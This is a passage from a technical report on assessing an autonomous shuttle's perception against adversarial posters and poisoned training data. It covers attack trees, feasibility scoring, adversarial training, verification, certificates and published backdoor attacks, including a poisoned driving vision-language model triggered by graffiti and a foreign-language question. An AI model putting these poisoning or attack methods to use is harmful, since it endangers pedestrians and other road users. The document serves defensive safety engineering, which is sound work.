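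For the camera feed, "no action" meant no image. A hardware failure or someone tampering with the lens could cause this and make the cart stop unnecessarily. The team recommended checking that the feed was live and the picture quality adequate. Neither check would catch an adversarial poster, since the picture would be live and sharp. To identify that attack, the team would have to apply a prompt such as "wrong value" to the detector's output.

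A more useful finding was that an attacker could trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction. Safety engineers often treat stopping as the safe response to a fault, and security engineers may not know when stopping is dangerous. But the study doesn't show how much the combined approach added, because nobody did separate safety and security analyses of the cart for comparison. The cart was also a research vehicle with little security.

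BSI notes that attacks typically don't create new hazards but can make existing ones much more plausible. Lisova and colleagues expect a joint analysis to uncover new hazards too, although they kept the original hazard list in their accelerator example. BSI's view seems more accurate for the shuttle, since any safety engineer would list "hits a pedestrian" as a hazard. The security engineers mostly add new causes and new combinations.

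The revised edition of BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026) covers physical as well as cyber risks. The published scope of the 2025 draft specifically included computer vision that reads road signs. That makes it easier to argue that a sticker on a road sign belongs in the analysis, but the document is a code of practice and contains only recommendations.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, not just component failures. William Young and Nancy Leveson extended it to security as STPA-Sec. Applied to the shuttle, the method would start with a loss, such as a pedestrian's death, and then identify unsafe control actions, such as the planner not commanding the brakes when someone is in the way. The team would next ask what could cause this. One possible cause is that the object list is wrong and the planner receives no other indication of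 the error. An empty list can mean that the road is clear or that perception has failed, and the planner cannot distinguish between the two. Giving it a way to do so would help against posters, fog and poisoned data.

*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) argues for the method mainly on the grounds that controlling one vulnerability can deal with several threats, and that threats keep changing. STPA-Sec doesn't rate how easy each attack is, which is a drawback for the shuttle's developers. Lisova and colleagues add that it isn't aligned with any standard, so the team would still need a HARA and a TARA for the assessor.

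The best experimental evidence is indirect. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply STPA and two traditional techniques to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took inexperienced analysts longer, and the experiment covered only accidents. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) describes a comparison on autonomous vehicles in which STPA-Sec was stronger on human and organisational aspects, while a rival method, CHASSIS, focused on information flows and what an attacker might do. Neither result shows that STPA-Sec finds more than separate safety and security analyses combined.

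A combined fault and attack tree is better than separate trees at finding failures that involve both a fault and an attack. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back through AND and OR gates to the failures that could cause it, and an attack tree does the same for an attacker's steps. For the earlier two-channel design, a safety team's tree would include ordinary misses by both sensors, and a security team's tree might include a poster that fools both. Only a combined tree is certain to include the poster fooling the camera while the lidar has an ordinary miss. If the poster stands at a crossing where shuttles have to brake for someone 500 times a day, and the lidar misses one pedestrian in 10,000, both sensors would miss a pedestrian this way about once every 20 days.

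Researchers have published methods for analysing safety and security together for years. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) lists, among others, an integration of fault and attack trees from 2009 and attack-fault trees from 2017. However, *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) cites a 2023 survey that found no model that precisely represents how safety and security interact. Most methods combine parts from the two fields without adding new measures.

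The evidence for attack trees alone is better. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to build attack trees from descriptions of vehicle components. In four industry projects, the system found 11 critical attack paths, which penetration testers confirmed. This result doesn't show what adding faults to the trees would have contributed.

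### The hidden pedestrian in both procedures

For the shuttle, the safety engineers would rate the event "does not brake for a pedestrian in its path at 50 km/h". A collision at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. An urban shuttle spends much of its day near pedestrians, so exposure is E4. Nobody is driving, and the pedestrian may not be able to jump clear, so controllability is C3. Together these ratings give ASIL D, and the safety goal is that the shuttle shall brake in time for any person in its path. The rating does not take the poster into account, but doing so could not raise it because ASIL D is the highest level.

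The security engineers would choose the list of detected pedestrians as the asset and its integrity as the property to protect. The damage scenario is a fatal collision, which they would rate as severe. The threat scenario is a poster that makes the perception software leave a pedestrian off the list. In one attack path, the attacker gets hold of the software, designs a pattern, prints it and puts it up near a crossing. In another, the attacker prints a pattern that somebody else has published.

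An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives example scores for the five feasibility factors. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The scores below are one plausible reading of those examples.

| Factor | Designing the poster | Printing a published design |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | One day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
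| Knowledge of the shuttle | Confidential software: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Public street: 0 | Public street: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Ordinary printer: 0 |
| Total | 34, very low | 0, high |

Under the shuttle's threat model, the attacker already has the software. Leaving out the 7 points for obtaining it gives 27, which is still a very low feasibility rating. For a severe impact, the standard's example risk matrix gives a risk value of 2, nearly the lowest, for designing the poster and 5, the highest, for printing it. The risk value could therefore rise from 2 to 5 on the day someone posts a working pattern online, with no change to the shuttle.

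Until then, the two procedures give conflicting results. The safety engineers must meet an ASIL D goal, but the security engineers have a risk value of 2, which many organisations would consider low enough to retain, provided somebody recorded the reasons. If the security team closes the item, the perception developers will never receive a requirement to resist the poster.

Neither standard has a rule for settling this. The 2025 draft scope from BSI broadly makes security management responsible for identifying threats, vulnerabilities and possible mitigations, and safety management responsible for assessing consequences and managing the safety risk. Under that division, the security engineers decide how feasible the poster attack is, but they can't accept the risk of a death on the safety team's behalf. Under the 2018 edition, teams should also not dilute safety requirements when they bring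 in security.

The shuttle's developers could therefore use feasibility to decide which attacks to test first and how much effort to put into each, but not to waive the safety goal. If the teams still disagree, the person who signs the safety case should decide and record why. That person should assume that a working attack design will eventually be published, because the shuttles will be in service for years.

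### Turning the goal into a requirement

"Brake in time" becomes testable once the team works out when it is too late. If the shuttle travels at speed *v*, the brakes take time *t* to respond and the shuttle then slows at *a*, its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 6.9 + 16.1, or about 23 m. The earlier figure of 26 m assumed braking at 5 m/s². Stopping in 23 m leaves 37 m of the sensors' 60 m range, or about 2.7 seconds, in which to detect the pedestrian. If one detection were enough to start braking, an attack would have to hide the pedestrian for 26 frames in a row.

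The tracker makes the attacker's job easier because it needs three detections in a row. An attacker who could choose the frames would only have to spoil every third one, or eight of the 26. In that worst case, the detector would meet a requirement to find the pedestrian in at least two-thirds of frames, but the tracker would never register the pedestrian. The requirement therefore has to apply to the tracker's output over a whole approach.

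It also needs a margin. If the tracker confirms the pedestrian at 18 m instead of 23 m, the shuttle will still be travelling at about 28 km/h when it reaches them. Those 5 m take less than four frames. The team might therefore require confirmation by 30 m, which leaves half a second to spare. The full requirement could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker has a copy of the perception software and can run it without limit. They can put up one flat printed object of up to 2 m² beside the road. They cannot touch the vehicle, its training data or the pedestrian. They want the shuttle to drive on. |
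| Measure | The share of complete approaches in which the tracker has not confirmed the pedestrian by the time the shuttle is 30 m away |
| Threshold | At most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence, for every pattern that an independent team can design in eight person-weeks |
| Conditions | Speeds up to 50 km/h; dry road; daylight or street lighting; a clear view from 60 m; adults, children and wheelchair users in the shuttle's path |

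The figures are illustrative, but each one needs a basis. The eight person-weeks follow BSI's suggestion that a team might design a system to withstand attackers up to a chosen level of capability. BSI cites a five-level scale from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A level 4 attacker, such as a well-organised criminal group, can spend several person-weeks on a system, and a level 5 attacker, such as a hostile state, can spend several person-years. The shuttle's developers would be claiming that it resists level 4 attackers, and they would need other plans for level 5, such as incident response.

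The threshold of 1 in 1,000 comes from the earlier two-channel example. At that success rate, 200 attacked demands a year would cause as many missed pedestrians as ordinary failures do. But one poster at a crossing with 500 demands a day would reach 200 attacked demands in under ten hours. The threshold therefore makes sense only if the operator can find and remove a suspicious poster within hours. Otherwise the team needs a stricter threshold, which would require far more than the 3,000 failure-free approaches per pattern needed for this one.

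The conditions matter because the stopping distance depends on them. On a wet road where the shuttle can brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 31 m to stop from 50 km/h, so confirmation at 30 m would be too late. It would have to slow to about 42 km/h to bring the stopping distance back to 23 m. The developers must either extend the requirement to wet roads or make sure the shuttle slows down on them. The requirement specifies a "clear view" because an attacker could put a board in front of the pedestrian, and no perception model can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a board.

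By contrast, a requirement that the model be "robust to adversarial examples", which is close to the safety goal in the Pavlitska workflow, works as a general aim, but a tester couldn't use it to pass or fail a shuttle. The developers and the assessor could argue indefinitely about whether the shuttle had passed, because they could interpret the requirement differently. In research, an adversarial example is often a digital image with tiny changes to its pixels, so a team could test a few of those, report a good score and claim to have met the requirement without printing a poster. A strict reading would require resistance to any alteration of any size, which no model could achieve.

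Poisoned training data, including the yellow-umbrella backdoor, needs a separate requirement, because this threat model rules out access to the data.

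## Testing and proving that a perception model resists attack

The shuttle's developers can gather two main kinds of evidence that a poster won't make the shuttle fail to detect a pedestrian. They can attack the model and count how often they succeed, or they can prove mathematically that no attack within a stated limit will succeed. Tests can use a real poster on a real street, but they cover only the attacks tried. Although a proof covers every attack within its limit, that limit is usually far too small to include a poster.

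### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the attack may have been weak. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports attacks on DETR-R50, an object detector. On unaltered photographs, the detector scores 42.1 out of 100 for mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well it finds, locates and labels objects. Attacks designed on other models had little effect, and a tester who tried only those would have wrongly reported that the detector was robust. An earlier attack designed for this type of detector cut the score to 4.1, and the paper's own attack cut it to 0.97 with the same number of steps and the same limit on pixel changes, about 3% of the brightness range.

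Researchers have also built networks with failures that standard attacks struggle to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 test cases, some with such failures. A verification tool, which searches for either a proof or a failing input, found failing inputs in 45 of the 60. The cases are artificial, but they show that a model can pass a standard attack test and still have failures within the tested limits.

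An *adaptive attack* is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Suppose the developers add a filter that blanks out any unusually busy part of the camera image before it reaches the detector. An ordinary adversarial poster is busy, so the filter removes it and the model passes the test. An adaptive attacker would run the filter and the detector together and search for a smoother pattern that the filter doesn't remove and that still causes the detector to make an error.

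Many defences have failed this way. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a cycle in which developers trained models to resist single-step attacks, attackers switched to multi-step ones, and researchers responded with defensive distillation, which attackers then defeated too. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, report that detector defences which mask suspicious areas, filter unusual signals inside the network or add a protective frame to the image can also be vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

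An assessor can judge a failed attack only if the report shows how hard the testers tried. For the poster requirement, the report might include the following:

| What to report | For the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Full access to the detector, the tracker and any input filter |
| Attack's objective | To stop the tracker confirming the pedestrian, with all defences switched on |
| Limits | One flat printed object of up to 2 m² beside the road |
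| Effort | Person-weeks, search steps, restarts and every pattern tried, including failures |
| Checks on the attack | Results without the defence, and with larger posters until the attack works |
| Results | Successes out of complete approaches for each pattern, with the worst listed first |
| Ordinary performance | Missed pedestrians without an attack, for the same software version |

The checks on the attack are particularly useful. If even a poster covering most of the camera's view can't fool the detector, the attack software is probably faulty. The test in the last row is meant to catch a defence that resists posters by making the shuttle worse at everything else.

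### Training a model against attacks

In *adversarial training*, developers attack the model while they train it. For each batch of images, an algorithm searches for the change δ that causes the largest error *L* within a stated limit. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that error. In symbols, it looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(θ, image + δ) ]

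Adversarial training has held up better against adaptive attacks than most other defenses, because the model is trained on attacks generated with knowledge of its parameters. But it protects best against the kind of attack used in training.

Li and colleagues tried to widen that protection for detectors. During training they put an adversarial patch at a random place within the box around each object, keeping only the parts of the patch that affected the error most. They also made a barely visible change to the whole image. The trained detector's average precision in finding people was 60.2% and 56.4% under two attacks that use patterned clothing. The first result was 29.7 percentage points better than the best previous defence. Training on patches alone protected poorly against clothing attacks, and doubling the patch size made the model less robust to various attacks. The shuttle's developers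 therefore can't assume that training on the largest possible poster will protect against smaller ones.

Even improved detectors lose a lot of accuracy under attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) discusses RobustDet, a detector with extra components for handling altered images. RobustDet scores higher than two adversarial training methods on both clean and attacked images, but its score falls by at least 20 mAP points under attack.

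Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images, as it did for the ground robot described earlier. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published classifiers trained this way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their accuracy was 50 to 84% on unaltered images and 26 to 64% under attack. One of the strongest reached 78.8% on unaltered images and 62.1% under attack.

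*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) suggests that developers can reduce this loss of accuracy. The paper studies models that work out where a camera is by matching its picture to known places. With ordinary adversarial training, two such models had already lost 9.5 and 6.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images after three passes through the training data. With the paper's modified method, they had lost 4.6 and 4.7 points when they were most robust, and they matched 47.3% and 55.3% of attacked images correctly. Ordinary adversarial training eventually made the models more accurate under attack, but by then they had lost 13 to 14 points on clean images. These models don't detect pedestrians, so the trade-off could be different for a model that does.

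Whether adversarial training is worth the loss in ordinary accuracy depends on how often people attack. In the earlier two-channel example, 20 attacked demands a year cause ten missed pedestrians, and ordinary failures cause another 0.2. Suppose adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from one in two to one in ten but made the camera miss ten times as many pedestrians in ordinary use. Attacks and ordinary failures would then each cause two missed pedestrians a year, for a total of four instead of 10.2. With no attacks, the same training would increase missed pedestrians from 0.2 to two a year. Under these assumptions, the training reduces harm only if there are at least five attacked demands a year.

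Another approach limits how sensitive the network is to changes in its input. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of *L*, changing the input by some distance changes the output by at most *L* times that distance. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) applied this limit to most of a standard detector. Combined with adversarial training, it raised the detection score on attacks not used in training by up to 15 points over adversarial training alone. They did not limit the part that positions the bounding boxes or claim a mathematical guarantee for the whole detector.

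### Proving that small changes cannot alter the output

Formal verification of a neural network starts with an exact statement about its inputs and outputs. For an image classifier, the statement is usually that the label stays the same if no pixel value in a particular photograph changes by more than ε. A verification tool then tries to prove this for every possible combination of changes within that limit.

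The simplest method calculates a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. Suppose the final decision is "pedestrian" when 2*a* − *b* is above zero, where *a* and *b* are values from the previous layer. If the permitted changes keep *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2*a* − *b* must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. This is always above zero, so no permitted change can change the decision.

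In a deep network these ranges become too wide because the method ignores relationships between values. For example, if *a* lies between 0 and 1, the method treats the two terms of *a* − *a* as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. The best tools track some of these relationships. If the range is still too wide, they split the problem into smaller cases and examine each one, but they can run out of time before finding an answer.

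Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, in which eight teams took part. The 2026 results include 13 tools. The table shows some results for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in 2026.

| Test | Network and images | Proved | Failing input found | Undecided |
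|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Simplified YOLO detector, 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | Up to 1.8 million parameters, at most 64 × 64 pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| General photographs | VGG16, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera movement | Small networks, 32 × 56 pixels | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs | Two small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The object-detection result is the most relevant to the shuttle. In 66 of 72 cases, the tool proved that at least one box would still report the same object with enough confidence, whatever small changes someone made to the image. However, the tool's own developers proposed this test. They replaced the main part of the original YOLO detector with a much smaller network and trained the resulting detector to resist attacks. They also used images only 52 pixels across. At that size, a camera image of a whole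 street would show a distant pedestrian as a pixel or two.

The VGG16 result shows that a proof is sometimes possible even for a large network. Some of those cases allowed changes to only one pixel, so whether a proof is possible also depends on the size of the permitted change. For camera movement, the permitted shifts included 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than the movement of a shuttle's camera whenever the vehicle goes over a bump.

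The traffic-sign networks failed for a different reason. In 36 of the 45 cases, the tool found inputs that changed the network's answer, so no proof could exist. Those inputs give developers actual failures to investigate. The networks used a simplified arithmetic intended for small computers, so the result may not apply to ordinary sign-recognition networks.

Verification is more practical for small networks with a few meaningful inputs. One long-standing test uses 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. The original proofs took from seconds to days, but in 2026 the winning tool completed many in about two seconds. A proof for such a network can cover a range of situations instead of tiny changes to one photograph. If the shuttle's planner had a small learned component that chose a following distance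 from speed and gap, its developers could try to prove that it never chose an unsafe distance. The proof would assume that perception had measured the speed and gap correctly.

Verification tools can be wrong. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, another leading tool gave 94, and an early prototype gave 955. These counts include answers that lacked the required failing input. One tool reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, whereas the overall winner managed 123. The winning tool's developers, who also proposed this test, had filtered out most cases with known failures, so a false proof might go unnoticed. An assessor should want an independent check before accepting the 77 additional proofs. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

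Many verification tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a vehicle's processor rounds numbers, so a result close to the limit could change on different hardware. Developers would need to show that the proof still applies to the version that runs in the shuttle.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report from ISO (2021) that gives an overview and sets no requirements. Part 2, an International Standard from ISO (2023), covers formal methods. According to Part 2, an attempt to prove robustness can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

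The contents list in ISO (2023) names four properties to assess. Stability is whether the output stays the same across a range of inputs, sensitivity is how much it varies, and relevance is which inputs influence it. Reachability is whether a system controlled by the network can enter particular states, such as being too close to the vehicle ahead.

Part 3 will cover statistical methods. ISO lists it as a draft on which voting closed on 28 April 2026.

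The series helps a team choose a method, apply it consistently and report what it assessed. But the shuttle's developers would still have to choose the range of inputs, and the standard wouldn't stop them from choosing one too small to include a poster. So an assessor who sees a claim of conformity to part 2 should ask for the range before looking at the result.

### Randomised smoothing

Verification tools have to follow every calculation in a network, which limits the models they can handle. *Randomised smoothing* treats the model as a sealed box and works with almost any classifier. Suppose a classifier labels an image either "pedestrian" or "empty road", with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The procedure has four steps:

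1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Calculate a cautious lower estimate, *p*, of how often the classifier would give that label if someone kept adding new noise.
4. If *p* is above one half, calculate the certified radius:

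*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.99 becomes 2.33. Cullen and colleagues give the general formula, which multiplies σ by half the difference between the Φ⁻¹ values of the probabilities of the two most likely labels. With only two labels, the second has a probability of 1 − *p*, and the formula reduces to the one above.

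The certificate guarantees, at the confidence level used in step 3, that no change smaller than *R* will alter the answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies. If the model gave nearly all the copies the same label before the shift, it will still give most of them that label afterwards.

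With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of the three colour values in every pixel by 0.5 makes 7,500 changes, with a combined size of √(7,500 × 0.5²), or about 43. This is about 75 times the certified radius. Even the change to a single pixel, with a size of 0.87, exceeds the radius.

The certificate does not cover the sticker, but the sticker may still fail to fool the model. Adding more noisy copies wouldn't help much. Even if the model gave every one of 100,000 copies the same label, *p* would be about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius would be only 0.95. More noise would increase the radius for the same *p*, but covering the sticker at *p* = 0.99 would take a σ of about 19. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make the image unrecognisable.

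The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the shuttle would have to process noisy copies of every frame while driving. At ten frames a second, even 1,000 copies a frame means running the model 10,000 times a second, though processors can run the copies in parallel. An assessor should check that the vehicle uses the smoothed classifier, because a team could easily certify that one and install the original.

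### Certificates against patches

A patch certificate suits a sticker better because it allows for any change within a small area of the image. The usual method uses masks to blank out part of the image. If a mask covers the whole patch, the attacker's pattern has no effect on what remains.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser, an existing masking defence, to German traffic signs. It assumed one square patch covering 2.4% of the image and used 36 overlapping masks, arranged so that at least one would cover the patch wherever the attacker put it.

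The defence first runs the classifier once with each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If a mask gives a different answer from the majority, the defence keeps that mask in place and adds each of the others in turn. If the answer stays the same every time, the defence returns it, since the first mask may have covered a patch that changed the answer in the other runs. If no minority answer passes this check, the defence returns the majority answer.

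To certify an image, a tester applies every single mask and every pair of masks to a clean version whose correct label is known, which makes 666 combinations for 36 masks. If the classifier is right every time, no patch within the limit can change the defence's answer. The mask that covers the patch always gives the correct answer and passes the second check. Any mask that gives a wrong answer fails that check, because one of the added masks covers the patch.

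With a normally trained network, the method certified only 4.8% of the test images. Speed-limit signs differ mainly in the digits at the centre, and a mask large enough to cover the patch could hide those digits. With a smaller network, Saxena and colleagues could certify none of the 651 speed-limit images. They then trained the networks on images with the same masks applied, concentrating on the centre. This raised the certified share to 60.0% for the larger network, but its accuracy on clean images with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

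They also tested actual patches, and the larger network with the defence and the new training was right 85.7% of the time. But they had designed those patches to fool the network without the masking defence, so this was not an adaptive attack. Accuracy on the same images against the best possible attacker must lie between 60.0% and 85.7%, and the lower figure is the one to use in a safety argument.

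If a sign 75 cm wide filled the image, the permitted patch would be a square sticker about 12 cm across. The certificate would not cover two separate stickers, a longer strip or a larger square. The tests used digital patches on 2,000 images, and each network was trained only once. The guarantee would hold for any pattern printed on the patch, but light reflected from the patch onto the rest of the sign would change pixels outside the permitted area.

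Researchers distinguish between certified recovery, which guarantees the correct answer, and certified detection, which guarantees a warning about a harmful patch. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) developed a certified detection method that can also certify some images the model misclassifies. A warning could be enough if the shuttle had a safe way to respond.

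Most recovery certificates start from a clean image, which the shuttle won't have if somebody has already put up a patch. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking method to certify recovery for images that already contain a patch. Without such a method, the 60.0% figure measures performance on a test set and can't be used to decide which of the vehicle's current answers to trust.

#### Why detectors are harder to certify

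An object detector must find an unknown number of objects and draw a box around each. It then discards overlapping boxes that seem to show the same object, so a change to one box can determine whether another is kept. Lébé and colleagues point out that these steps make guarantees difficult and describe certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage. Li and colleagues say that existing certificates cover only very small changes and take a long time to compute.

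According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), ObjectSeeker, a method designed for detectors, masks parts of the image without needing to know the patch's size, shape or position. It can certify that a patch within the threat model will not hide a particular object. It improved certified robustness by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods and reduced ordinary performance by about 1%. The certificate covers only hidden objects, so an attacker might still create a false pedestrian and make the shuttle brake.

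A certificate also has to allow for a patch that takes up more of the image as the shuttle approaches. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a camera would show a square 2 m² poster as 47 pixels wide at 30 m and 141 pixels wide at 10 m. A pedestrian at 30 m would be roughly 57 pixels tall and 17 wide, so a mask large enough to cover the poster could also hide the pedestrian.

### What the evidence could support at ASIL D

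The shuttle's braking goal is rated ASIL D. Attack testing is the only evidence here that can include the printed poster, the real camera, the tracker and the brakes. It could support a claim that the shuttle met its threshold of one successful attack in 1,000 approaches for each pattern an independent team designed with a stated amount of effort, but not a claim that no effective poster exists. Adversarial training can improve the test result, but a record that the team used it shows careful work and doesn't replace the test.

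Formal verification could support a strong claim about a small learned part of the planner if the inputs were meaningful and somebody had checked the verification tool. For the camera model, verification and smoothing could show that slight sensor noise would not change particular outputs. Neither could support a claim about posters or rule out the yellow-umbrella backdoor, since an umbrella is a much larger change than they cover. Certificates against poisoned training data are a separate kind of guarantee.

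A patch certificate comes closest to what the shuttle needs, although 60% is far from 999 in 1,000. The gap is less discouraging over a whole approach, because the shuttle has about 21 frames between 60 m and 30 m and its tracker needs three detections in a row. If a method could certify 60% of frames for pedestrians, and certified frames occurred independently, about 94% of approaches would include three certified frames in a row. On those approaches, no patch within the limit could stop the tracker from confirming the pedestrian. The real share could be much lower, because a pedestrian who is hard to certify in one frame will probably be hard to certify in the next. Testers could measure it by counting the approaches that include three certified frames in a row.

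Cullen and colleagues think that research on certificates is pursuing the wrong goal. They argue that a certificate measures only how far an image is from one with a different label, not whether the current label is right, so an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. In their example, a useless classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for every image. They also warn that certificates can help an attacker search for weak points, and that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other defences. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, but the shuttle's assumed attacker has the software and could calculate them.

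They acknowledge the reply that partial protection is still better than none. The objection is also weaker for a safety assessment done before the shuttle enters service, because testers know the correct label of every test image and can count only certificates for correct answers. The useless classifier would then score badly. The objection is much stronger if the vehicle relies on certificates while driving, when nobody has checked the label.

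Their criticism that certificates often address the wrong threat is harder to answer. A certificate against tiny changes to every pixel can be valid and still give almost no assurance against an attacker who prints a poster. The developers should therefore compare the certified limit with the attacks in their threat model before they start work on the proof. For the poster attack, patch certificates are worth pursuing, but the shuttle must have evidence from adaptive tests on complete approaches.

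## Protecting training data and checking for poisoning

Attack tests and certificates apply to a finished model and can easily miss a backdoor, so the shuttle's developers also have to protect the training data.

### Where an attacker could enter

The fleet records the shuttle's training data on the street, where someone could stage objects for it to capture. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who puts an object on cars that data-collection vehicles are likely to pass.

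The shuttles then upload their recordings, which an intruder could alter in transit or in storage. People then label the pedestrians in each image, often at an outside company, where one bribed employee could label them wrongly. If the developers also buy recordings or download public datasets, they depend on someone else's controls over all the earlier steps. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who alters part of a public lidar dataset, including the labels, and releases the result.

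Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained model published by someone else, meaning they train it further on their own data. The published model may already contain a backdoor. An attacker who gains access to the training computers can change the data after all checks on it are finished, or change the model's parameters directly.

The entry point determines what the attacker can change. Parsons and Li think a realistic attacker can alter scenes but not labels, because public datasets go through label review and driving companies tightly control their own labelling. That assumption seems too optimistic for a developer who sends images to a contractor for labelling. The shuttle's developers should rate the feasibility of each entry point separately.

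### What poisoned data can do

An *availability attack* makes a model worse in general. A *targeted attack* makes it wrong about particular inputs, such as the view of one junction, without the attacker having to alter anything there afterwards. A *backdoor* has no effect until its trigger appears in the input. Availability attacks are the easiest to notice, but even an attack on one class of object can be conspicuous. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites an experiment in which poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify one class 99% of the time, and notes that ordinary validation would probably expose the attack.

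BadNets gave the best-known early demonstration of a backdoor in traffic-sign detection. The researchers added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to pictures of American stop signs and labelled the altered signs as speed limits. Three detectors, each trained with a different sticker, then read 90 to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87.1 to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean images. When the researchers put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, a detector reported a speed limit with 95% confidence. However, the attacker in this study controlled the whole training process, which requires far more access than adding a few images to the training data.

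Newer attacks need fewer changes to the training data. Parsons and Li altered 16 of 3,260 lidar frames, or 0.5%, by adding the points that an object on a car would reflect. They left every label correct, making this a *clean-label* attack. When pedestrians and cyclists carried the object, the trained detector reported 73% of them as cars. The figure was 42% when a random arrangement of points was used in the same way.

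The detector failed to recognise almost every pedestrian and cyclist with either the random or the optimised points, but the random points made more of them disappear altogether (58% against 26%). For the shuttle, missing a pedestrian is worse than mistaking one for a car, because it would brake for a car in its path. The attack also transferred poorly to another type of detector. With 10% of frames poisoned, the random points caused more misclassifications there than the optimised ones at the main confidence setting. All these results come from simulated points and a single training run for each model.

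In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts the next few camera frames and passes what it has learned about the scene to a planner. In some training clips, they pasted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, with no rider, so the model learned to predict that the rider would disappear. With 5% of clips poisoned, the model erased the rider and the planner kept going in 86.2% of triggered cases, compared with 12.5% for a cleanly trained model. The researchers did not alter the planner's training data. They tested one system and went no further than the planned path, so the experiment doesn't show how often a vehicle would have hit the rider.

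A trigger can also combine an image with text. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) made a driving vision-language model respond to graffiti on a wall when it appeared together with a question in a different language. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack worked 90% of the time, with no accidental activations. The success rate overstates how practical the attack is, because someone on the street can paint the wall but usually can't choose the language of the vehicle's instructions.

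*Behavioural cloning* trains a model to copy recorded actions. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), an attacker who added a small red patch to 2.31% of the training examples, all correctly labelled, gained almost complete control of the model whenever the patch appeared.

| Model | Trigger | Share of training data altered | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign detector (Gu and colleagues) | Small sticker | Not stated; attacker ran the training | 90 to 94% |
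| Lidar detector (Parsons and Li) | Object on a person | 0.5% | 73% |
| Copied actions (*Dataset Poisoning Attacks*) | Red patch | 2.31% | About 100% |
| Video prediction and planning (Shuai and colleagues) | Delivery rider | 2.5% | 70.0% |
| Video prediction and planning (Shuai and colleagues) | Delivery rider | 5% | 86.2% |
| Vision-language model (Wang and colleagues) | Graffiti and language | 10% | 90% |

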